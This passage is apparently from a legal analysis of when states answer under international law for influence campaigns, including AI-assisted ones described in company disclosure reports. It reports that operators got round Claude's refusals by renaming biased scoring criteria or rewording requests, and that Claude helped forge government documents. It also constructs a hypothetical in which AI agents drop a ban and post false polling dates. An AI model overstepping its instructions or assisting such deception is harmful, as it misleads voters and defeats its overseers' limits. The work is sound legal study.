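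The *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003 shows how much proof the Court can require. The United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship. Other mines found in the area had serial numbers matching mines from an Iranian vessel, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The evidence against Russia over the Talarico video is also circumstantial. The accounts had shared earlier Storm-1516 material and the video used familiar methods, but someone else could imitate the methods, and the same influencers could work for several clients.

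The evidence about the Center is more direct. A court would still treat the Treasury's announcement as one government's account, and that government would be a party to the dispute if the United States brought the claim. In *Nicaragua* the Court gave particular weight to official statements that acknowledged facts unfavourable to the state making them, whereas the Treasury's announcement supports the accusing state's own position. Germany's assurance that it has solid proof would add almost nothing unless Germany produced some of that proof. Allied intelligence services share information, so the two governments' agreement is useful only to the extent that they reached their conclusions separately.

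A claimant would have a stronger case with payment records for the server and the apartment, the officer's messages to Korovin, or testimony from somebody who received the instructions. The American facilitators may be the easiest witnesses to obtain because they are within reach of US courts. Documents in Moscow would be much harder to get. In the Bosnian case, the Court declined to order Serbia to produce uncensored records of its defence council. The Court has allowed victim states to rely more freely on inference when events happened in territory under another state's exclusive control, but it has required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

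Sanctions procedures test the evidence more seriously than a press briefing does. The German government says that all 27 EU members receive an evidence package and must agree to each listing. A listed person can generally inspect the evidence, respond to it and challenge the listing before the EU's court. But these procedures are about whether that person meets the sanctions criteria, so the court does not have to decide whether Russia has breached the ban on intervention.

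### What a victim state may do

Germany announced in December 2025 that it would support new EU sanctions on individuals. It also said that from January, EU countries would monitor Russian diplomats' cross-border travel within the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free travel zone. Summoning the ambassador was retorsion, which requires no prior breach by the other state. Most travel bans and asset freezes aimed at private individuals are also retorsion, because a state generally has no duty to admit them or let them use its banks. A treaty or an official's immunity can make such measures unlawful unless the government has a legal justification.

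European governments have continued to use sanctions, including a joint EU and British package imposed on 13 July 2026. Law360's *UK, EU Impose Joint Sanctions On Russian Cybernetworks* describes the targets as senior military intelligence officials and proxies behind cyberattacks and anti-Ukraine propaganda, while CNA's *EU, UK hit Russia with joint sanctions over cyber attacks* (2026) focuses on accusations against the FSB, another Russian intelligence service. In November the EU sanctioned 30 more people and two entities, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference). The new measures also allow the EU to ban transactions involving servers and other equipment, which could obstruct a campaign more than asset freezes, since those have little effect on people who keep no money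 in Europe.

The German spokesman promised "a series of countermeasures to make Russia pay a price", and news reports repeated the word "countermeasures". Smirnova, in the interview with Göbel, used it for steps such as strengthening online platforms and investigating politicians' financial links. In the legal sense, a countermeasure is an act that would otherwise be unlawful, and none of these steps obviously is. Germany's use of the word therefore does not amount to accusing Russia of acting unlawfully.

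If Germany instead broke into the Center's server in Russia and disabled it, it would need to justify the operation, because it regards sovereignty as a binding rule that covers loss of function. The justification would be that Russia had first committed a wrongful act against Germany. If Germany had misjudged the attribution or the law, it would itself be responsible for a breach. On the British view of sovereignty, the operation might be lawful without being a countermeasure.

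Under the ILC Articles, Germany's response must also aim to make Russia stop and repair the harm, which fits badly with making it "pay a price". Germany would first have to call on Russia to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Britain has said that a state responding to covert cyber operations does not always have to give notice, because a warning could let the other side move its equipment. The response must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, so temporarily shutting down a server is easier to defend than destroying it. It cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must end once Russia complies.

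The ten months between the vote and Germany's accusation would not in themselves rule out countermeasures, because a state can use them to obtain reparation for a finished breach as well as to stop a continuing one. According to NPR, the operations active in the US midterms had also targeted elections in Germany in 2026, so Germany could still demand that they stop. The server's location could be a bigger problem. The Treasury did not say where the apartment was, and if it was in a third country, Germany's claim against Russia would not excuse a breach of that country's rights.

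States disagree about whether Germany's allies could also take countermeasures. In *Nicaragua* the Court reserved countermeasures for the victim. The ILC Articles leave open what other states may do when the broken obligation is owed to the whole international community. Estonia argued in 2019 that states should be able to take collective countermeasures to support a victim of cyber operations. France rejected the idea the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to support it. Estonia's argument is attractive for small countries that cannot disrupt a foreign intelligence service alone. But several governments could then act on one government's secret evidence, and all of them would be in breach if that evidence was wrong.

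Some lawyers cite the freezing of Russian central bank reserves since 2022 as state practice supporting collective countermeasures. The freeze is a poor precedent for Storm-1516 because it responded to a war of aggression. The obligation not to wage such a war is owed to every state, but it is less clear that the ban on intervention is too.

The dispute over collective countermeasures matters less if Storm-1516 has wronged several states separately, because each could respond to its own injury. Linvill says the same operators attacked half a dozen European countries in the six months before the American midterms. Each country would need evidence about the campaign against it, because the Treasury's findings about a GRU officer in 2024 do not establish who ordered a video aimed at another country two years later.

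## Nine campaigns exposed in 2026: which of them a state would answer for

The Center for Geopolitical Expertise used a private server, but many operators use commercial models, whose sellers can read the prompts. All nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Claude models. The operators ranged from Iranian state institutions to one person in Bangladesh. If the company's evidence is right, a state would probably have to answer for the people behind three of the nine campaigns. Even then, it is hard to name a state that any of them coerced.

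The table sorts the operations by their link to a state. The reach column uses the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale measures how far content spread, so a high rating does not show that anybody changed their mind.

| Operator and target | What Claude did | Reach | Link to a state that Anthropic found |
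|---|---|---|---|
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies; audiences in Iran and abroad | Campaign plans, doctrine manuals, target databases, posts in six languages | Three | Each operator worked within or for a named state institution |
| One operator; the Muslim Brotherhood, UN experts, the war in Sudan | Briefings, testimony for a UN session, files on 18 members of the European Parliament | Three | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
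| Russian-run radio station; Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Four | A network under Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media; Moldova, Latin America, Africa | Articles, screen captions, voiceover scripts | Not rated | State-owned outlets published the work |
| LKM Company, France; audiences on six continents | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two | None; client unknown |
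| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey; Malaysia | Voter targeting, software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two | None; client unknown |
| Iranian exile opposition; Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonation of a real activist, profiles of people in Iran | Two | None |
| One operator in Bangladesh; rural voters | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three | None |
| One operator in Kenya; Kenyan voters | Posts in batches of 50 | One | None |

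### Iranian institutions

Attribution is easiest in the Iranian case. One of the three operators worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is under the culture ministry. If that body is part of the ministry, its staff's official acts are Iran's conduct under Article 4, and a claimant would not need to establish who ordered each post. The operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around the block on Claude in Iran, but they named their institutions, roles and locations in conversation, and some of their documents carried official footers.

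The status of the other two bodies is less certain. A provincial Islamic Propaganda Office ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad, and a director-level official worked at the Bina Cultural Observatory. Anthropic calls all three state institutions, but a court would look at Iranian law and at how the bodies work in practice. If the seminary office turned out to be outside the state apparatus, a claimant would have to rely on Article 5 or Article 8. The Mashhad office also used dozens of activists to repackage the security services' public statements under invented names. Those activists may be private individuals, in which case their posts would be attributable to Iran only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

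Much of this content circulated on Iranian platforms. Propaganda that a government aims at its own people may violate their human rights, especially when it targets a persecuted minority such as the Bahá'í, as some of this did, but it does not intervene in another state's affairs. The foreign part of the programme was planned for 20 languages, but Anthropic does not describe a demand on any government or an attack on any particular election.

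The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations could matter more here, because it forbids diplomats to interfere in the internal affairs of their host country and its text does not mention coercion. One Iranian operator wrote that the job of cultural attachés should be "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they spread. If an attaché with diplomatic status secretly placed such stories in a host country's political debate, that country could allege a breach of the treaty without proving coercion, though it would probably just expel the attaché.

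### The operator tied to UAE officials

One person used Claude to maintain an AI persona named "Deadshot", whose standing instructions described a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator funded about 300 fake accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent Sudanese voices, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. The operator also compiled hostile files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

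Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials "with high confidence" and called it "UAE-directed" in a heading. Article 4 applies if the operator was an official, but if the operator was a consultant, Article 8 requires state instruction, direction or control. The published evidence is an instruction file that lists senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. A consultant acting on orders would send reports to officials, but so would one hoping to win a contract. Anthropic may hold better evidence, but it has not published any that settles the point.

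A claimant would then have to identify a state that was coerced. The ban on intervention protects states, and neither the UN nor the European Parliament is one. UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, have immunity from legal process for what they say in their work, but compiling a hostile file on one is not legal process. The files on European lawmakers would become more serious if somebody used them to blackmail a government into changing its policy, but nobody has reported that. Sudan's government could argue that the testimony misled the Council about a war in Sudan, but misleading an international body does not take any decision away from Sudan.

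### When Russian state media act for Russia

Anthropic had "high confidence" that people using four Claude accounts passed their work to Russian state-owned or state-funded media, which published it. The users included a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service and an employee of a state-owned outlet. That finding does not establish that the Russian government told any of them what to write.

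A news outlet's conduct, like any other company's, is not attributable to the state merely because the state owns it. RT and Sputnik belong to organisations with their own management, and producing news is not obviously an exercise of governmental authority under Article 5. A claimant would usually have to rely on Article 8 and prove that the writer was connected to the outlet, and the outlet to a state body that ordered or directed the story. The employee built captions and scripts partly from material supplied by the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and the defence ministry. Using a ministry's bulletin does not show that the ministry controls the newsroom. But if the ministry writes a false story in that bulletin, then regardless of who broadcasts it, the ministry has acted for Russia in writing it.

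Attribution would often achieve little, because governments broadly accept that a state may address foreigners openly through its own broadcaster. The covert parts give a claimant a more promising case. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel presented as independent. The former editor's stories about Moldova appeared on Sputnik Moldova's channel and on RIA Novosti, another state outlet. Other sites then repeated them, so a reader might think several newsrooms had confirmed the same claim.

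Some of those claims were fabrications about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Electing a parliament falls within Moldova's reserved domain. But one post that Anthropic traced had about 2,000 views, and governments still disagree about whether a false story can be coercive.

### A Russian-run radio station in Bangui

The Central African operation reached the most people of the eight that Anthropic rated, because its content was broadcast every day on FM radio. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo that supported the government and attacked France and the opposition. The operator also used Claude to manage the staff. Contracts required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", and Claude scored journalists' articles and recommended whom to keep. When Claude flagged the political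 weighting in the scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The operator also forged communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry.

Anthropic tied the operator to Politology, formerly the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group, and said that the SVR was believed to have taken it over in late 2023. Journalists have gathered separate evidence on this. *Russian agents* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reported that the SVR oversees the network and finances it through two front companies, and identified two officers in charge of its operations. According to Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine*, leaked documents show that nearly $100,000 was set aside in May 2024, partly to run the radio station. The station had dismissed an earlier Forbidden Stories investigation as "false allegations".

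If a claimant could prove all this, Russia would find it hard to deny responsibility. The officers' own acts are Russia's under Article 4. Paying for the station would not be enough to make its broadcasts attributable to Russia, but officers running the operations would provide the direction that Article 8 requires. The claimant would still need to show that the officers directed this campaign, because general oversight of a network with offices in several countries falls short of effective control over one radio station. Evidence of both a budget line for the station and orders about what to broadcast would be far more persuasive than either alone.

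### Whether the government's consent is a defence

The campaign supported the government of the country where it ran. Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles, a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot treat that act as a wrong against it, so long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. In Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice also described intervention as allowable when a government requests it, though not when the opposition does. Coercion would be hard to show in any case, because a campaign that a government welcomes does not force it to do anything.

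Nobody has published an agreement by the Central African Republic to the radio operation. RUSI's *Central African Republic leader defends Russian mercenary presence* (2025) concerns the president's support for Russian fighters in the country, but accepting foreign fighters is different from accepting a foreign newsroom that poses as a local one. The operator prepared several texts for the presidency's spokesperson, which suggests cooperation, although Anthropic does not report that anyone in the presidency asked for them. The operation also forged letters from the country's gendarmerie, which a government would be unlikely to agree to. The International Law Commission wrote that a state's consent must be clearly established, and a court cannot presume it merely because the government benefited.

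Consent is also limited in scope and time. In a 2005 judgment on Ugandan troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court held that Congo's consent to their presence had not been open-ended and that Congo could withdraw it without any formality. Layan and colleagues reported that seven "Russian specialists" from the same network arrived in La Paz in July 2024 to help President Luis Arce. If Arce invited them, his invitation would hardly cover covert activity in Bolivian politics after he left office in November 2025.

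IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) describes a draft strategy under which the SVR would help place "Russian influence agents" in the leadership of the UN mission in the Central African Republic. The country's government could not consent to this for the UN, because a government can consent only on its own behalf.

The government also cannot give away the rights of individuals by consenting. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing Enemies* (2026), from a project that tracks the group's successors, reports that the station announced the arrest of an "American spy" in May 2024. The man was Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American non-profit, and in the media storm that followed, outlets accused him of working for the CIA. In Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*, a local journalist who had worked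 for the network describes cash payments and brutal intimidation. He went into hiding after an encounter with a police commissioner. If local police helped the network intimidate people, the government's consent would worsen its own position and would not excuse Russia for violating those people's rights.

The government's consent is also harder to assess if it depends on Russian fighters to stay in power. Coerced consent is invalid, but governments often accept foreign help because they badly need it, and need alone does not invalidate consent. The answer is different under Ohlin's self-determination theory, which treats the people as the victim, because it is doubtful that an incumbent could consent on their behalf to a campaign against its own opponents. The theory is attractive here, but governments have shown little sign of adopting it.

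### Firms that sell influence to unknown clients

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local newspapers, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The firm had Claude rewrite the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which suggests it was working for paying customers rather than promoting a cause of its own. Anthropic caught the network after the sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

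The company found signs that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but no evidence that any government directed the work. It describes a heavy focus on Congo, but the 318 articles on the subject are less than 4 per cent of the total. Most of them took the Congolese government's side. Even if that government was a client, Article 8 would attribute to it only the work it ordered, because the firm's relationship with each client is separate. Stories that favour Congo would not obviously coerce Rwanda, or the readers' own governments, into anything.

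BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a product it advertised as "military-grade". Its platform sorted Malaysian voters by constituency, managed fake accounts and produced a false dossier against an opposition politician. The operator asked for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, though that does not show that he or his office requested them. The firm also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Its fake news site republished Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed, but copying free articles does not show that the site was working for those outlets.

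If the client was Malaysian, a foreign company was helping one domestic faction against another, and no foreign state intervened. If the client was a foreign government, the result could depend on who operated the dashboard. The posts would be that state's own conduct under Article 4 if an intelligence officer ran the accounts, and BBS would only have supplied the equipment. If BBS staff ran them to order, the claimant would have to rely on Article 8 and prove the order. A government can therefore be more exposed when it buys access to a platform than when it hires a firm to run the accounts.

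The firms' nationality does not make their work the conduct of France or Turkey, although both states may have duties to act against harmful campaigns on their territory.

### Campaigns with no foreign state behind them

The Iranian exile operation could have done more direct harm to individuals than any of the others. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran and its political front, and found that at least four participants worked for the front's official media. Their shared agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. The network also built profiles of people inside Iran, some including arrest histories. Iran's political system is within its reserved domain, but the ban on intervention does not bind an exile group, because it is not a state. Anthropic names no government sponsor,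 but a government that had paid for the campaign could be in breach, particularly if the money supported an attempt to overthrow the Iranian government by force.

In Bangladesh, one operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no state direction or funding, and no proof that the party was involved. Some stories favoured Indian interests, but that alone does not show that the operator worked for India.

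The Kenyan operator praised the energy minister and attacked the opposition before the 2027 election, and used the same methods to promote retail brands. The tone suggests that the operator was close to the ruling coalition, but Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement. If a Kenyan ministry had ordered the posts, they would be Kenya's conduct under Article 4. Even then, no other state would have a complaint about intervention, though Kenyan voters might have a complaint under human rights law.

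### What an AI company can see that a government cannot

A government that investigates a campaign usually starts from the published posts and works backwards. An AI company can read the brief, the drafts and the operator's corrections, sometimes before anything appears online. These records are especially useful for proving intent because they can contain evidence that the finished article doesn't. In one of the Russian state-media pipelines, an operator produced claims that Claude had flagged as unverified and told Claude to drop the caveats. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

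The records may also show a chain of command. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that used a fake research organisation to damage Ukraine's reputation and apparently to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology but did not attribute the campaign to it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, higher than any of Anthropic's nine.

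A claimant under Article 8 would look for evidence such as regular reports to a superior, but this superior is unnamed. Operators also have reason to exaggerate their successes to the people who pay them. Some of their claims can be checked against public events. Antoniuk, for example, reports that certain false stories spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

The local researchers who worked for the fake organisation apparently did not know that Russians ran it. Their ignorance should not protect Russia if a Russian state body ordered the campaign, because the people who recruited them and used their work knew what they were doing. As with AI agents, the legal analysis concentrates on whoever set the task.

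An AI company still sees only the use of its own product, not the bank transfers, phone calls or meetings that an intelligence service may be able to trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The request shows that the person wanted such a campaign, but not whether it went ahead with another company's model.

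### Why "high confidence" is not a legal finding

A confidence level shows how sure analysts are of a particular finding, so a reader has to check whether that finding meets the legal test. In the UAE case, the finding is a link to officials, while Article 8 requires instructions, direction or control. In a surveillance case in the same report, Anthropic assessed with low confidence that an operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, not a state security organ. That distinction determines whether a claimant can rely on Article 4, which covers state organs, or must prove instructions, direction or control under Article 8, even though to an investigator it is a detail about the same adversary.

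The companies sometimes say that their evidence is inconclusive. In one report on China-linked posts, OpenAI wrote that shared content was "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" between two operations, though it strengthened the impression of one. In another case, the company banned accounts in Iran that had placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented journalists' names, but did not identify who was responsible. Accounts that originate in Iran and write in Persian could belong to a ministry, a contractor or enthusiasts.

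No one has tested the UAE finding in a procedure where the accused state could answer it. Anthropic published a description of the instruction file, but a judge would want the file itself. Anthropic's report is also inconsistent on a point that would matter in court. Its summary of trends refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the account of the UAE case Anthropic says it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its audience.

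News coverage that only repeats Anthropic's findings does not corroborate them. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) and Sergie's *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (2026) both reported what Anthropic had found. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court warned that many reports from a single source are worth no more than that source. The Central African case is stronger because All Eyes on Wagner published its own report in July 2026 on Politology's use of Claude and ChatGPT, two months before Anthropic published. The two accounts are not independent, though, since Anthropic began its inquiry after a tip from the same researchers and cites their reporting as confirmation of who was involved. Anthropic adds its own record of how the operator used Claude.

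In its 2005 judgment on Congo and Uganda, the Court said it would treat single-source material with caution and prefer records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. By that standard, the operators' conversations are better evidence than the company's report about them. If State B learned that F had used a commercial model, it should ask the provider for the logs, payment details and connection records, and for an analyst who could explain them. The International Court cannot order a private company to provide any of this, so State B would need the provider's cooperation or help from the courts of the provider's country.

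Logs can also be misleading, because someone who wanted to embarrass the UAE could write an instruction file that named its officials. Payment and connection records would help to rule this out, since they are harder to fake than text.

### The companies' interest in their own accounts

AI companies have commercial reasons to present these campaigns as they do. In its report, Anthropic repeatedly notes that Claude refused requests and that the company disrupted campaigns before they found an audience. It also says that operators did not use its most advanced models in any of the influence cases. These claims may all be true, but they are also good publicity. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) notes that the same report accuses Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities. OpenAI has a similar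 stake in some of its findings, since *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns arguments about its own industry.

Anthropic makes some admissions against its own interest. It reports that the operator of the Turkish firm's platform negotiated milder wording after a refusal and kept building, and that Claude helped to produce the Central African forgeries. Such admissions are more credible than praise, as the International Court recognises for states. But these admissions concern what Claude did. They do little to support Anthropic's findings about states, because naming a foreign government as the sponsor does not run against the company's interest.

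Anthropic says it selected notable and novel activity, not a typical sample. None of the nine campaigns originated in the United States, where the company is based. Perhaps American operators did not use Claude for this work, or used it without Anthropic noticing. A state accused on the basis of the report would certainly ask why no American campaign appears in it, and Anthropic's published evidence is not enough to answer.

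## An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

An operator's files can show what people asked AI agents to do, but the agents may do things that nobody asked for or that the operator had forbidden. State A's ban on false statements about when and how to vote has counted in its favour so far, but it is less clear how much the ban helps if the agents break it.

The following case is hypothetical and is not based on any known campaign. State A gives a group of AI agents the goal of reducing a hostile party's vote in twelve marginal constituencies of State B, and forbids them to spread false voting information. The lead agent keeps the goal and the ban in its memory file. Five days before the election, it starts a new agent for each constituency and passes on the goal without the ban. The new agents clone the social media accounts of the local election offices and announce that flooding has moved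 polling day from Sunday to Tuesday. Nobody in State A ordered these posts or saw them in advance. State B discovers the posts two days later, but many of the party's supporters never see the correction and miss the vote.

State A's responsibility depends largely on who ran the agents: one of its own ministries, the company F, or a vendor that sold it a finished service. In any of these cases, State A might first argue that a machine, not a person, published the posts.

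### What an AI agent is in law

Lawyers have discussed this argument mostly in relation to autonomous weapons. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that an AI system remains its user's tool, however independently or unpredictably it operates. If soldiers launch an attack and a fault makes the weapon strike civilians, the attack is still an act of the soldiers and their state. She relies on the history of the ILC Articles. Roberto Ago, the special rapporteur whose reports shaped the attribution rules, wrote that attribution had "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". On this view, a court can attribute the system's actions to the state if the people using it were doing the state's work, even if they did not cause each thing it did.

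Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. She thinks that attribution requires human conduct with a causal link to the breach, so she looks for the person whose conduct mattered most. That is often someone other than the operator, who may formally approve a system's recommendations without a real chance to assess them. In that case, Boutin would look to the officials who chose the system and decided how to use it. Her reasoning applies well to persuasion campaigns, where whoever set the agents' goal and limits contributes far more to each post than an official who approves several hundred an hour.

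Boutin also considers future systems so independent that the link to any human conduct might be too weak. She suggests that such a system could itself count as acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but finds this problematic because it treats software as a kind of person. In *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rohit Gupta says that she absolves the state in this situation. That misreads her, since she was proposing a way to hold the state responsible and concluded that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility.

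Gaeta's objection to Boutin is stronger. If the decision to deploy a fairly independent system is a sufficient link to the breach, it is hard to see why the same decision would not be sufficient for a more independent system. The International Law Commission also left causation out of the general conditions for attribution. The disagreement does not affect the constructed case, because both writers would look to the people who launched the agents.

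Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that a commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon is enough to attribute its effects to the state. But she thinks it may be unfair for the state's responsibility to depend on a finding that the commander did wrong, especially if the weapon passed its legal review and then failed in conditions like those of its tests. For fully autonomous weapons, she proposes treating the system as an agent of the state, much like a state organ. She takes the term "agent" from a 1949 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which defined an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the organisation acts.

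Pacholska presents this as a suggestion for future law. Gupta replies that the current rules are built around human beings and that her proposal needs some basis in the law of responsibility. The Court also uses the word "person" in its definition. The concern about fairness is weaker than it looks, because attributing conduct to a state does not require punishing the official involved. Pacholska's proposal is limited to weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and that nobody can stop once they have begun an attack. The agents in State B, however, broke a rule they never received, and their operators could have switched them off.

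The legal scholar Jaemin Lee is more doubtful. According to Verfassungsblog, Lee argues that AI systems may eventually escape human control so far that they demand legal personhood, and that it would then be problematic to hold a creator or owner responsible for actions it neither knew of nor controlled. Lee concludes that state responsibility for AI will depend on what lawyers decide about the nature of AI.

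Lee's argument has several good answers. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army research paper, describes autonomy as "a form of control as opposed to an absence of control", which people exercise before they switch the system on. Legal personhood also does not free a state from responsibility. Companies are legal persons, and a state is still responsible for what they do on its instructions. In the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Haataja considers software with some legal personality and concludes that its link to the people who created it would still be enough for attribution. Lee's concern about knowledge and control would also apply to officials who act without a state's knowledge, yet the state is already responsible for what they do.

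An AI agent's decisions can surprise its developers without breaking the link either. In 2016 the research agency of the US Defense Department held a contest in which computer systems defended their own software and attacked their rivals' without human intervention. Haataja reports that the developers of Mayhem, the winning system, were "often surprised" by its decisions about which flaws to repair. They had still given it its goal and techniques and entered it in the contest.

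### When a ministry runs the agents

If officials in one of State A's ministries run the agents, the campaign is State A's conduct under Article 4 of the ILC Articles. State A would then cite the ban as its defence. But under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ, or of a body exercising governmental authority, remains the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided the organ or body was acting in its official capacity.

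The classic example is the Caire case. Mexican officers tried to extort money from Caire, a Frenchman. When he did not pay, they took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible even if the officers had acted against orders, because they wore uniforms and used army barracks, and so appeared to be acting for the state.

Article 7 concerns people who disobey instructions, and Gupta points out that it covers the person who deploys an AI system, not the system itself. Which article applies therefore depends on what went wrong in the ministry. If an official left the ban out of the new agents' files to improve the campaign's figures, that official contravened instructions and Article 7 applies directly. If every official followed orders and the software failed to pass on the ban, no one disobeyed, and Article 4 is enough because the posts came from official work. State A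 is responsible for the posts in both cases. It would be odd to hold a state responsible when an official deliberately broke a ban but not when its officials failed to check the software.

The requirement of official capacity is harder to apply to a covert campaign. In Caire, the officers' uniforms linked the crime to Mexico, but the cloned accounts carried no sign of State A and borrowed the authority of State B. A court would have to rely on less visible facts, such as whose servers and budget the operators used and what task their superiors had given them. These facts are enough if the officials were carrying out their assigned campaign. It is unclear whether using the ministry's equipment would be enough if an official secretly rented its AI agents to a private client. The officers in Caire also wanted money for themselves, but their victim could see that they were soldiers.

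In an armed conflict, a stricter rule makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and Gaeta notes that some lawyers extend this rule to acts that members of those forces commit in a private capacity. No comparable rule applies to officials running an election campaign in peacetime.

### When F runs the agents

F is neither an organ of State A nor a holder of public powers. Boutin thought Article 7 might also apply to an AI system acting under a state's direction or control, but Gaeta points out that it covers only conduct attributed under Articles 4 to 6. State B must therefore rely on Article 8, which makes the ban much more important.

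According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives private people lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully, but their disobedience makes no difference if the state had effective control. The result therefore depends on whether State B can prove effective control or only instructions.

If State B can prove only that State A gave instructions, the ban is a serious obstacle. An order to weaken a party may cover posts that State A never saw, but it is much harder to argue that it covers something it expressly prohibits. State B could reply that the false dates were part of carrying out the mission, since they reduced the party's vote, as State A intended. It could also argue that the Commission had lawful instructions in mind, whereas the order to run the campaign was itself unlawful. This second argument works only if the campaign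 was already a breach without the false dates, which most governments would probably doubt.

State B's most practical argument is that State A was not serious about the ban. If the contract paid F according to how far turnout fell among the party's supporters, a court might give the written ban little weight, because State A had rewarded the result the ban was supposed to prevent.

If State A had effective control, it would be responsible for the false dates even though it had forbidden them. For example, it would have effective control if its service reviewed the agents' output every day and could stop them at any time. The uncomfortable result is that a state may be responsible for a broken ban because it supervised its contractor closely, when a state that ignored the contractor's work might not be. The same is already true when contractors employ people, but AI agents make it easier for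 a state not to supervise, since a campaign can run for weeks without anyone having to ask State A a question.

State A's position also changes once it learns of the posts. If F reported the false dates and State A told it to carry on, the later posts would be made on State A's instructions. If State A said nothing and kept paying, State B could use the silence as evidence that State A had never meant the ban to be followed. But silence alone would not mean that State A had adopted the posts as its own under Article 11.

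Boutin's method helps State B less here than it would against a ministry, because F's staff chose the agents, divided the work among them and failed to pass on the ban. State A's officials decided only to hire F.

### When State A buys a finished service

In the last version, a vendor is already running a campaign against the party for several clients. State A pays to join, selects the twelve constituencies from a menu and ticks a box that excludes false voting information. The vendor decides everything else.

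Because State A chose the constituencies from a menu, the answer depends on whether the vendor's agents would have been active there anyway. If they would have been, State A only paid, and Article 8 does not cover the posts. If the vendor entered those constituencies because State A selected them, State A ordered at least that part of the work, and the analysis is the same as for F.

State A might only have paid. Boutin points out that when state organs buy AI technology, the purchase is itself the state's conduct and can breach an obligation before anyone uses the system. She argues that a state must test what it buys and cannot excuse itself by wilful blindness. But the duties she relies on come from the law of war and human rights law. One treaty requires states to determine, before they acquire a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful. None of her examples is a duty to test persuasion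 software for its effect on a foreign election.

State B would therefore have to show that the payment itself was an unlawful intervention, as American funding of the contras was. That depends on what State A was paying for. If the vendor had published false polling dates in earlier elections and State A knew it, State A would seem to have ticked the box to protect itself. If the vendor had no such record, State A could say that it had paid for argument and false identities, which may not be coercive.

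### Testing the claim that agents' actions are not attributable to states

In 2025 Just Security published the claim that the actions of AI agents are "not directly attributable to a state". This is literally correct, because no provision of the ILC Articles attributes the output of software as such. Every basis for attribution involves a person, a group or an organ.

The claim is misleading if it suggests that using agents protects a state from responsibility. When the ministry runs the agents, their posts are attributable to State A through the officials who run them, and the word "directly" makes no practical difference. When F or a vendor runs them, attribution may well fail, but it might fail for the same reasons if F had employed human typists and one of them had posted the wrong date. The article also says that international law prohibits states from using AI agents to interfere in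 democratic processes abroad, a prohibition that would have little effect if states were never responsible for what their agents did.

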